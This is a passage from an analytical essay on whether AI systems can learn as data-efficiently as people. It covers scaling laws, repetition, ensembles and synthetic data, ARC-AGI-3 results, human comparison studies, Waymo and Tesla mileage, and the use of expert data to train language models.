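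This usually predicted the loss of held-out models better than the ordinary Chinchilla form, though the two did about equally well on the original Chinchilla measurements. The derivation above still works, because k applies to the same sum before and after the change in size. With their constants for one large set of training runs, an infinitely large model needs 2.7 times less data, and with those for another, 7.7 times less. The ordinary Chinchilla form, fitted to the same runs, gives 8 and 14 times less. Patel's claim that different constants would not change the nature of the result therefore holds up, but the better-fitting law favours large models less than the one he used.

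This evidence doesn't rule out a different result far beyond the fitted range. The brain could be an example, since it is an enormous network trained on very little data, and nobody has built an artificial network like it. But we can't infer from the brain that an artificial network that large would learn from so little data, because the brain also differs from these networks in its structure, its method of learning and its experience. The artificial networks that come closest to this combination of large size and little data have so far done worse than the law predicts, unless their developers changed the training method.

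Patel's argument also assumes that equal loss means equal skill. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. People are bad at this, and language models from 2022 were already better. A person with 200 million words of experience has learned skills such as planning a trip or following an argument, but has not matched a leading model's loss. Nobody knows what loss a model needs for each of those skills, so the law can't be used to calculate how much text a model would need to acquire them. Under the law, though, it is very unlikely that developers could keep today's performance and cut the text to a human amount just by adding weights.

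### Trading computing for data

The Chinchilla law describes training in which a model trains on each piece of text once. For a developer who runs short of text, the simplest way to use more computing is to repeat the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. The benefit then fades, and further passes add little after about 40.

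Too many passes over the same text harm a model by making it overfit, which means it learns accidental details of that text that don't hold elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) treats repetition as having both a benefit like that of new text and a penalty for overfitting. The penalty rises faster for larger models and smaller collections of text, so adding weights can make a model less data-efficient. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds a similar penalty to the Chinchilla form, which cannot represent overfitting.

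Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied what a developer could achieve with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, also Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The team fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages the model from memorising details. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better than smaller ones, but with quickly diminishing returns. Their loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under standard settings.

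They did better still with an ensemble, a group of models that train separately on the same text from different random starting points and average their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text contains several clues to what comes next and each model happens to learn different ones. The team lowered the estimated limit to 3.17 by using large ensembles of large models.

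Ensembles are relevant to the argument from copies because their members add no new experience, yet together they get more out of the same data than one model does. Running more networks can therefore improve data efficiency as well as save time, provided the networks differ. A single model can later replace the ensemble, which avoids most of the compute needed to run it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, trained a single model on a mixture of this and the original text, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

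In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce a varied group of models with less computation. They trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, repeatedly raising and lowering the size of its training steps in short cycles. Large steps push the model away from its current solution, and small steps let it settle into a new one, which the team saved. After the first few cycles, each new version was also trained to match the predictions of the one before. The team then used text held back from training to decide how much each saved version counted in the average. The longest experiment made 960 passes over the training text in total.

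The savings from these methods are:

| Method | Text available | Saving in data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model with strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.1-fold | Standard settings, with the best model size and number of passes |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million tokens | 3.75-fold | The same |
| Kim and colleagues, unlimited number and size of models | 200 million tokens | 5.2-fold, by extrapolation | The same |
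| Kim and colleagues, eight existing models given further training in mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5-fold | Ordinary further training on 73 billion tokens |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 12.9-fold on loss, 16-fold on test scores | A public training recipe called nanochat |

The last two results look best partly because they were compared with weaker baselines. In the mathematics experiment, Kim and colleagues raised the average score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5% by using smaller batches alone, but the run on 73 billion tokens did not have that improvement. The two figures for Mandal and colleagues show that measuring skill instead of loss changes the saving somewhat, at least on simple tests, but not by orders of magnitude.

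More computing does not automatically help. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier recipe for training on repeated data made models worse once the computing budget passed a modest level. The recipe kept settings such as weight decay fixed as models grew. Baron and colleagues fitted rules for adjusting these settings and used the rest of the budget for ensembles. On 100 million tokens, they lowered the loss from the old recipe's best of 3.35 to just under 3.20, using ten times the computing.

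It is unclear whether such savings would carry over to trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested four amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same with more text. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied repetition and paraphrasing in models with up to 600 million weights and found that computation becomes a poorer substitute for data as models and datasets grow.

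Another method is to have a model write more training text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The researchers then applied this model to the whole collection and trained a new model on the real and invented documents together. No outside model wrote any of the text, so any improvement came mostly from connections between documents that ordinary training had missed.

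Yang and colleagues compared three models with 3 billion weights, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The first was trained on the same 10 billion real tokens twenty times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. The second had 75 billion invented tokens in its training mix and scored 2.3 points higher than the first. The third was trained on 200 billion different real tokens and scored 5.5 points higher than the first, so the invented text provided 42% of the benefit of having twenty times as much real text. In a larger experiment with 50 billion real tokens, the share was 48%, although the comparison model there had only about ten times as much real text. These percentages are shares of a gain in test scores and do not mean that the method halved the need for data. In the smaller experiment, an automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the invented documents, compared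 with 1.8% of real ones.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that, on tests with long passages of code and encyclopedia text, training on long synthetic documents lowers the loss more than training on simple rephrasings does, and the gains show fewer signs of levelling off.

These methods together are still far from human data efficiency. Multiplying the 12.9-fold saving by the 7.1-fold saving from infinite size gives about 90, which would reduce the smallest of Patel's gaps from 50,000-fold to about 550-fold. This estimate is too generous, because Mandal and colleagues' model was already very large for its data. Test scores also suggest a large gap. After 960 passes, the group of models in *q0* scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25%. Yang and colleagues' model that reread 10 billion tokens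 scored 69%. A twelve-year-old has heard about as much language as *q0* had available and would probably do much better, though with the help of eyes, hands and teachers.

### Learning from examples in the input

The best argument that scale produces fast learners is based on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the input, rather than on pretraining becoming more efficient. Frank notes that this ability seems to appear only with very large amounts of training data, and that models trained on human amounts of language produced incoherent text at best.

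A scaling law for loss predicts that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, but not that a model will at some point be able to pick up a new notation from one example. Someone who expects more computing to produce a fast learner can therefore accept everything Patel says about pretraining. On this view, pretraining is slow but happens once and produces a system that learns quickly afterwards, and the data efficiency that matters is the number of examples the finished system needs for its next task.

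The argument is strong, and it describes something models really do. But Frank's point is about the amount of data, and developers have mostly increased data and model size together, so in-context learning is weak evidence that size alone would produce it. Children also learn new games from a few examples, without first reading trillions of words. In-context learning works best when the new task resembles something in the training text, which is one reason developers still buy large amounts of expert data for particular skills.

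The larger limitation is that the model retains nothing from such learning unless a program saves the text. For knowledge that fits in a few pages, such as a firm's style rules, saving the text and giving it to every copy of the model is faster and more reliable than merging weights.

It works less well for long experience. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an eight-hour working day contains 16,000 words. A model that could read a million words at once would reach that limit after about three months of one job, and 10,000 copies would together reach it in less than an hour. They would then have to summarise what they had learned, which may not work for practised skills, as in Patel's saxophone example. The model also has to process the notes again each time it starts afresh, and the notes and its fixed weights limit how good it can get at the task.

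To make the learning permanent, a developer has to change the weights, which again requires many examples. The work on synthetic text suggests that the model could supply many of these examples itself, by writing hundreds of variations on a single case it has understood in context. Yang and colleagues' results make this plausible for knowledge in documents. For skills learned on the job, the developer would also need a way to tell which invented cases were realistic, since training on unrealistic ones would make the model's mistakes permanent too.

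## Humans and machines learning the same new tasks

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, which people are bad at. Researchers can compare data efficiency more directly by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar task and counting how much experience each needs to learn it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short computer games made for such a comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to test his idea of intelligence as efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Players aren't told the goal or what the controls do, so they have to find out by experimenting. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has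 at least six levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and a system can think for as long as it likes between them. The score for each level is:

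level score = (h ÷ a)², up to 115%

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops it after five times as many, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text around it gives 115%.)

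The score for a game is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that matches people on five levels and never finishes the sixth gets 15/21, or 71%. If it finishes the sixth but takes twice as many actions as people, it gets 79%. The overall score is the plain average of the game scores.

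ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation set the human baseline. It paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Around ten people tried each game, once each, and nobody told them that the test involved AI. This account gives 458 participants, and the longer paper gives 486. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize changed this because a lucky early choice could decide the result.

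ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In published results for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players solved one game, but only two of fourteen solved another. The human baseline also excludes anyone who failed to finish a level, so on hard levels it reflects the better players. A perfect score is therefore well above what a typical tester achieved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

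### From under 1% to nearly 100%

| Model | Date (2026) | What the model could carry from one move to the next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Its own notes | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Its own notes | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by OpenAI | July | Its reasoning, condensed when it grew long | 38.3%, reportedly on the easier public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Its own notes | 62.7% |
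| GPT-6 Astra | September | Its reasoning, condensed when it grew long | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at ARC-AGI-3's release. A system would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of each six-level game and took three times as many actions as people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models and describes their mistakes. The models often identified what an action did but not the rule behind it, or mistook the game for one from their training. Sometimes a model finished a level but learned nothing that helped it with the next. The jump to 30.16%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), came only four months after the benchmark's release.

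The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only what it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and uses the developer's own method of shortening a long history. OpenAI had argued in July that the Standard harness put its models at a disadvantage, after GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with these two changes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings that any customer can use, provided that developers did not create them for this test and that the report states the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

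Memory made more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its scores across six levels of reasoning effort range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but stay between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the human test in one way, because a person on level 4 remembers what they were thinking on level 3. But people had no scratch pad, and their memory of earlier moves was probably much less exact than the model's. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions too.

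### Fewer actions than the median person

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These results come from a run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the run that scored 99.9% or any run with the Standard harness. The AGI Society repeats the figure when it discusses claims that AGI has arrived, but doesn't name the harness.

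This is strong evidence that a current model can learn an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person, or less. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person to explore them. Instead, the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Astra may do this by describing each game in its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, listing where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make.

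The human figures may overstate how much experience people need. Testers earned a bonus for solving games, but not for solving them in few actions. Clicking a button takes almost no effort, so trying it is often easier than working out what it will do. Players penalized for each move would probably think longer and move less. Astra's lead of about half might then shrink, but it wouldn't become the large human advantage that earlier comparisons found.

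The count also leaves out what the learner already knew. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score divides only by actions. The designers try to compensate by choosing games that nobody has seen, and Astra's scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. A developer could still train a model on many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test, which used coloured grid puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of them, the model used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. The new games differ more from their public examples than the old puzzles did, but ARC Prize's results can't show how much related practice Astra had in training.

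The score also doesn't account for computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's bill includes chips and the developer's profit, so the two costs aren't strictly comparable, but Astra was clearly more expensive.

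The games are also short. Half of all human attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes, and the designers aimed for games that a person could solve within about 20 minutes. The rules are fixed, and each game has a definite end. ARC Prize says this doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

The first premise of the argument from copies is that the system learns as well as a human. Astra now does so for skills that take a few minutes and fit in its input. The largest omission for this argument is lasting learning. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, so another copy gains nothing unless someone saves the notes.

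### Learning that changes the weights

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared people with models that did change their weights, through fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of new material). The task was to learn an invented ranking, by chess skill, of five famous Americans: Einstein, Elvis Presley and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy.

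Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". They answered true or false and then found out whether they were right. Each pair always appeared in the same order, which gave eight statements. The 72 people went through these twenty times, then judged 40 statements that covered every pair in both orders. Some of the 40 only required them to reverse a fact they had learned, for example to conclude that Einstein is worse than Lincoln because Lincoln is better than Einstein. Others required them to chain several facts.

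Han and McClelland gave the same task to three open models with about 70 billion weights each. They also tested in-context learning by including the statements and correct answers in the input.

| | Passes through the statements to exceed 90% accuracy | Accuracy on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 10 | 90% if Einstein ranked above Presley, 86% if below |
| Fine-tuned models | About 35 | 79% and 73% |
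| Models learning in context | 2 or fewer | Better than fine-tuning, below people |

The fine-tuned models answered the original statements perfectly but did no better than guessing on the reversed ones. They had learned the sentences but not the fact that both versions express. They also did significantly worse when the ranking defied most people's expectations by putting Presley above Einstein. People showed a smaller drop, which could have been due to chance.

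The most successful people, without being asked, put the five names in order in their heads and used that list to answer every question. They got nearly everything right, while people who memorised the separate statements had more trouble chaining them together. With in-context learning, the models did as well as the memorisers, but they matched the people who made a list only when the researchers supplied a similar list in the input.

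The human lead on the final test is less secure than it looks in the table, because Han and McClelland left out the 18 people who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. If those 18 had taken the test and guessed, the human average would have been about 79%, against 76% for the fine-tuned models. But the models' failure on reversed statements doesn't depend on which people were included. It also matters more for pooled learning, because a model fine-tuned on what its copies had seen might reproduce those exact cases but infer little from them.

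The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the 35 passes depend on the training settings, as Han and McClelland note. A developer could also add reversed and chained statements to the training material, much as Yang and colleagues trained on invented documents. In this experiment, models learned fastest when the information stayed in the input and slowest when they had to store it in their weights. This difference may still apply to newer models, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only the faster way of learning.

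### Learners that start from nothing

Language models have already trained on a huge amount of text when they start a new task, whereas EfficientZero V2, the Atari program from 2024, starts each game with random weights. It plays each game for two hours, or 100,000 decisions. It beat the human reference scores on just over half the games. A professional tester set those scores after also practising each game for about two hours.

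It needed so little play because it made heavy use of each moment of play. One part of the program learns to predict what will happen after an action and how many points the action will bring. Before each move, the program uses these predictions to search through possible futures. It also goes back over old games, works out better moves than the ones it made, and trains on those. This takes much more computing for each real game than simple trial and error. The program probably failed at games that need long exploration because it can't learn to predict a reward it has never found.

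Dreamer 4 later did something similar in Minecraft. On games that are new to everyone, though, pretrained models have since done better. In a trial competition for ARC-AGI-3 in summer 2025, the winner was a small network that learned during play which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far more than any language model scored at the full release, though the games were different. The ARC Prize Foundation says the top two entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. A year later, Astra finished almost every level using half as many actions as people did.

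Programs that start with no prior knowledge still learn much less efficiently than either people or Astra. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about fifty for the sixth, whereas EfficientZero V2 makes 100,000 decisions while learning each Atari game. The games are too different to calculate an exact ratio, but most of the gap probably comes from what the learner knew at the start.

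### How much of the human advantage is prior knowledge

Some researchers think prior knowledge explains most of the difference between people and machines. A learner with good expectations has fewer possibilities to rule out. Suppose a million rules could explain how a game works, and each observation rules out half of those that remain. A learner with no expectations needs about 20 observations to find the right rule. If experience has already narrowed the list to 16 rules, four observations are enough.

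The same calculation shows that a lack of expectations can't be the whole explanation. A perfect learner would need only 20 more observations for a list a million times longer. So a gap of several thousandfold also requires a learner that gets little from each observation, or a world where most observations are uninformative. But a perfect learner would have to keep track of every possible rule, which no real computer could do, so good expectations may save even more computing than data.

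In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much people depend on such expectations. They built a simple game where the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and collects a key to open a door. They then changed its appearance but not its rules, for example by replacing familiar objects with plain blocks or hiding which parts of the picture were objects. People solved the normal version in about two minutes but needed more than 20 for the hardest versions. In one such comparison, a reinforcement learning program did about equally well with and without familiar pictures, because it had no prior knowledge of what they showed.

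A tenfold slowdown means that people relied heavily on prior knowledge in that game, but it doesn't show that people without that knowledge would learn like the program, which needed far more play than people did in either version. Players of the disguised games still knew that they were probably controlling something on the screen, that the game had a goal and that it was worth remembering what had failed. No experiment on adults can remove all of that knowledge. Some disguises may also have misled people, which could make them slower than a learner with no expectations.

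*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes a program with built-in ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. This supports the view that the right starting knowledge can close much of the gap in learning efficiency between machines and people, at least in simple games. But the researchers supplied that knowledge by hand, and nobody knows how to write down everything a person uses to learn accounting.

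One view is that people get their prior knowledge from evolution, so a newborn brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of training, and pretraining only helps a machine catch up. Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the human genome is too small to hold the result of that training. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, or 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which counts a byte for each letter.) A model with 5 trillion 16-bit weights takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much, and only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training the weights happens during life.

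The genome argument rules out inheriting anything like a trained model's weights, but not a small amount of very useful knowledge. The idea that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight takes few bits to specify but saves an infant a great deal of learning. A genome could also specify a tendency to watch faces or to repeat actions that had a surprising effect. Whether to call this prior knowledge or a better learning method is partly a matter of taste. If evolution's contribution is that compact, AI researchers might be able to find something similar, so evolution would be a weaker excuse for machines' slow learning.

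The other possible source is a person's early life, including everything they have seen, heard and felt. Byrnes, like Patel, argues against this by pointing to people born blind or deaf. He estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together account for more than 99.5%, though he warns that the calculation is controversial. Someone born both blind and deaf would therefore receive less than 0.5% of the usual amount. He says such people are basically just as capable except where the missing senses matter directly. If the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent, losing that much of it should do far more harm.

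But the amount of data is a poor measure of what a person learns from it. Most of what the eye sends at any moment repeats what it sent a moment before. Touch can teach a child, with far fewer bits, that objects are solid, fall when dropped and stay where someone left them. There is also little evidence about people born both deaf and blind. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. The argument is therefore a good reason not to count raw sensory data as if it were training text, but a weaker reason to think that early experience matters little.

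Patel's remaining objection is that models need far more examples than an educated adult to learn each added skill. This objection applies regardless of where people's prior knowledge comes from. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single problem, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but programs trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't use robots for complex, open-ended work.

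This is the best of the three replies because it compares learners that both have something to build on. Text may still be the wrong foundation for some skills. Reading prepares a model better for law than for moving a robot arm, whereas a person has used their arms since birth. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that the objection no longer holds for every new skill. It applies best to skills that are too large or too hard to describe for a model to learn in context, so developers have to train them into the weights.

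### Equal experience for both

Byrnes answers the claim about prior knowledge differently, using his example of the teenage driver. He argues that if any known method could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager after the same eighteen years of experience, self-driving companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. He rejects the suggestions that the resulting program would merely be too big for a car's computer or too expensive to train.

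One critic of this argument thinks size is a large part of the explanation. The critic gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving experience. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers now in Tesla's cars. The estimate is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, and two years of driving is still several hundred times what a teenager needs. The critic agrees that some ideas are missing, especially about how a program should learn a model of the world that it can use for many tasks.

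Astra doesn't refute Byrnes, because it trained on far more text than any person reads and had nothing like a childhood. ARC-AGI-3 gives people and machines the same new experience, but Byrnes's comparison would also make their earlier experience equal. Judging whether AI researchers have found a learning method as good as the brain's requires counting everything the machine ever trained on. That training matters less to a company about to put ten thousand copies to work, which has already paid for it and mainly needs to know how quickly the copies will learn the job.

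## How deployed AI systems acquire skills

Companies already run thousands of copies of one system in real jobs, some of which take far longer to learn than a puzzle game. This makes the companies' records useful, but they are weak evidence about data efficiency. A company trains its system in whatever way earns the most money, so if data is cheap it will use plenty, even if the system could have learned from less. The amount of data used to train a product is an upper limit on what the system needed, and the minimum may be much lower.

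### Learning to drive

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 300 million miles without a human driver, according to an October report by the Chinese news outlet 观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. It had driven more than 18 billion miles by late November, 7.17 billion of them in cities, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, which cited Tesla's live counter.

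Waymo also practises in simulation. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but it is unclear whether this is a total or a weekly figure. The table assumes a total of 20 billion. It also uses Waymo's estimate that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

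| Driver | Miles | Compared with the teenager | Human driving lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager after 20 hours | 600 | 1 | Under 0.001 |
| Waymo on the road | 300 million | 500,000 times | 350 |
| Waymo in simulation | 20 billion (assumed) | 33 million times | 24,000 |
| Tesla with FSD | 18 billion | 30 million times | 21,000 |

The teenager also has about sixteen years of experience of the physical world. Patel says even with those years included, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. At 16 waking hours a day, sixteen years come to about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total miles come to 600 million hours, or 6,400 times as much, which fits his claim. Waymo's road miles come to 10 million hours, about 100 times as much, so for Waymo the claim holds only if simulated miles count.

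None of these totals measures training data. Waymo's road figure leaves out test drives with a person at the wheel but includes every trip the finished system has made for a customer. Waymo sells more than 500,000 rides a week, so its mileage would keep growing even if it stopped training. Tesla's counter adds up the miles driven on every version of the software. At least 9.48 billion of the 16.7 billion miles Tesla had recorded by October came from the previous twelve months, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. This recent mileage mostly reflects how many people were using FSD.

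Robotaxis also reach a higher standard of safety than anyone expects of a teenager after 20 hours of driving. Waymo's own data, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, shows about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, or about one such crash every five million miles, so most people would drive 850,000 miles without one. A company needs tens of millions of miles to measure a rate that low, so some of the mileage is for proving that the system is safe. Infobae reports that critics say a comparison with older cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic braking.

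Mileage is also an unreliable measure of how well a driving system learns, because the number of miles a system needs evidently depends a great deal on its sensors, maps and simulator too. Waymo runs a large driverless service on a sixtieth of Tesla's road miles. Its cars carry radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) as well as cameras, and use detailed maps. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision would take about 10 billion miles of data. Tesla passed that mark within months, but Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) argued that reaching it would not by itself make the cars ready to drive alone. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 10 million miles by early December, though Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised trips.

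### The computer in the car

A self-driving system also has to fit on a computer in the car. According to the LessWrong essay replying to Byrnes, this limit is probably a main reason such systems need so much data. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while leading language models typically run on machines with about 1,128 gigabytes. The car's computer could hold about 32 billion weights at four bits each if nothing else used the memory, and the human brain has more than 4,000 times that many connections.

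The Chinchilla scaling law suggests how much this could matter. Start with a compute-optimal model trained on an amount of data D, and replace it with a model f times smaller. To reach the same loss, the smaller model needs an amount D′, where

D′/D = [1 + β/α − (β/α) × f^α]^(−1/β)

With the refitted constants, a model half the size needs 2.5 times as much data, and one a fifth of the size needs about 70 times as much. Below about a seventh of the size, the expression in square brackets is negative, so no amount of data is enough. These constants come from text, and those for driving may differ. But the general pattern would limit how well any car computer can drive, and a system close to that limit would need enormous amounts of practice to improve slightly.

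Waymo partly avoids the problem by training large "teacher" models in data centres and having smaller "student" models imitate them. The student may need a huge number of examples, but the teacher can label as many as necessary. The car's computer therefore explains how much training the student needs better than it explains how many miles a company has to drive on real roads. Waymo also uses a model that understands both images and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but that model is too slow to control the car from moment to moment.

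### A fleet that shares what it learns

Waymo's fleet is the closest thing in everyday use to the merged copies that Hinton and Patel describe. Its roughly 4,000 cars drive about two million miles a week, which is a human lifetime of driving every three days. Waymo identifies poor driving through an automated critic and reports from passengers and local people. Other programs label the relevant recordings, and Waymo retrains its models on them and tests the result in simulation before release. A mistake by one car can therefore lead to better driving by cars in other cities.

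All these cars do the same job, so the fleet doesn't show that copies in different professions could merge their skills. It also can't show how well a single car would learn without the others.

Simulation lets Waymo practise events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. In one example from Waymo (2026), a post introducing its latest simulator, the simulator starts with a real recording of a car driving the wrong way, then generates what the cameras and lidar would have detected as Waymo's car avoided it. But Waymo says that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless miles, because a human driver may compensate for difficult situations without noticing. This supports Reed's view that some experience has to come from the real world. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since it has far more driverless miles than its rivals.

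### Teaching a language model a new skill

Developers of language models also use a great deal of material for each skill they add, although these models don't have to fit into a car's computer. Patel describes the usual process, in which experts first write examples of good work and explain their reasoning. They also write rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer. A rubric for a market research report might give points for correct totals and for naming the main competitors. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, making hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The expert examples have to come first because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer to reinforce.

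The work is specific. Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger documents, and consultants to write market research. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. He takes this as a sign that the models learn poorly.

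The spending supports him up to a point. If ten experts taught a model as much as 500, a developer could save money by hiring only ten, and its competitors would soon do the same. So the extra experts must add something, or at least developers must believe they do.

But the spending doesn't show how much the model would have learned from ten experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first ten bring a model to 90% of the quality it could reach, and another 490 bring it to 95% at a cost of $50 million. If the improvement is worth one cent a session and customers use the skill ten billion times, it brings in $100 million, so the developer hires all 500, even though the model could have learned most of the skill from ten.

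A new lawyer learns how one firm likes its contracts and can ask a colleague when something is unclear. A model has to serve thousands of firms that disagree about what makes a good contract, so developers hire some of the experts to supply that variety. A fairer test would train a model to meet one firm's standards and compare it with new employees after each had seen the same 5, 50 and 500 examples. Developers' spending on experts can't replace such a test. The number of attempts a model makes at each task is better evidence of how fast it learns, because variety between customers doesn't affect it.

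Patel has a second argument that data is responsible for most recent progress. He cites an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best private ones by only four months. A competitor can collect training data by asking a private model questions, he reasons, but can't copy its developer's training tricks that way, so data must matter more. The short gap could have other causes, such as published research, staff who change employers and cheaper computing. Even if Patel is right about where the improvements came from, models might have been able to learn just as much from less data, and developers may have had no reason to try.

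### How products keep what they learn

Fixing a chatbot's weights before release also protects it from abuse. Malicious users could teach a model that learned from every conversation to be racist, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. The absence of such learning from products therefore isn't a pure measure of what is technically possible. Developers have other ways to keep some experience:

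| Method | Where the experience goes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | Saved text that the model reads later | The model has to reread them, and some skills are hard to write down |
| Retrieval | A store of documents that a program searches | The search has to find the right passage |
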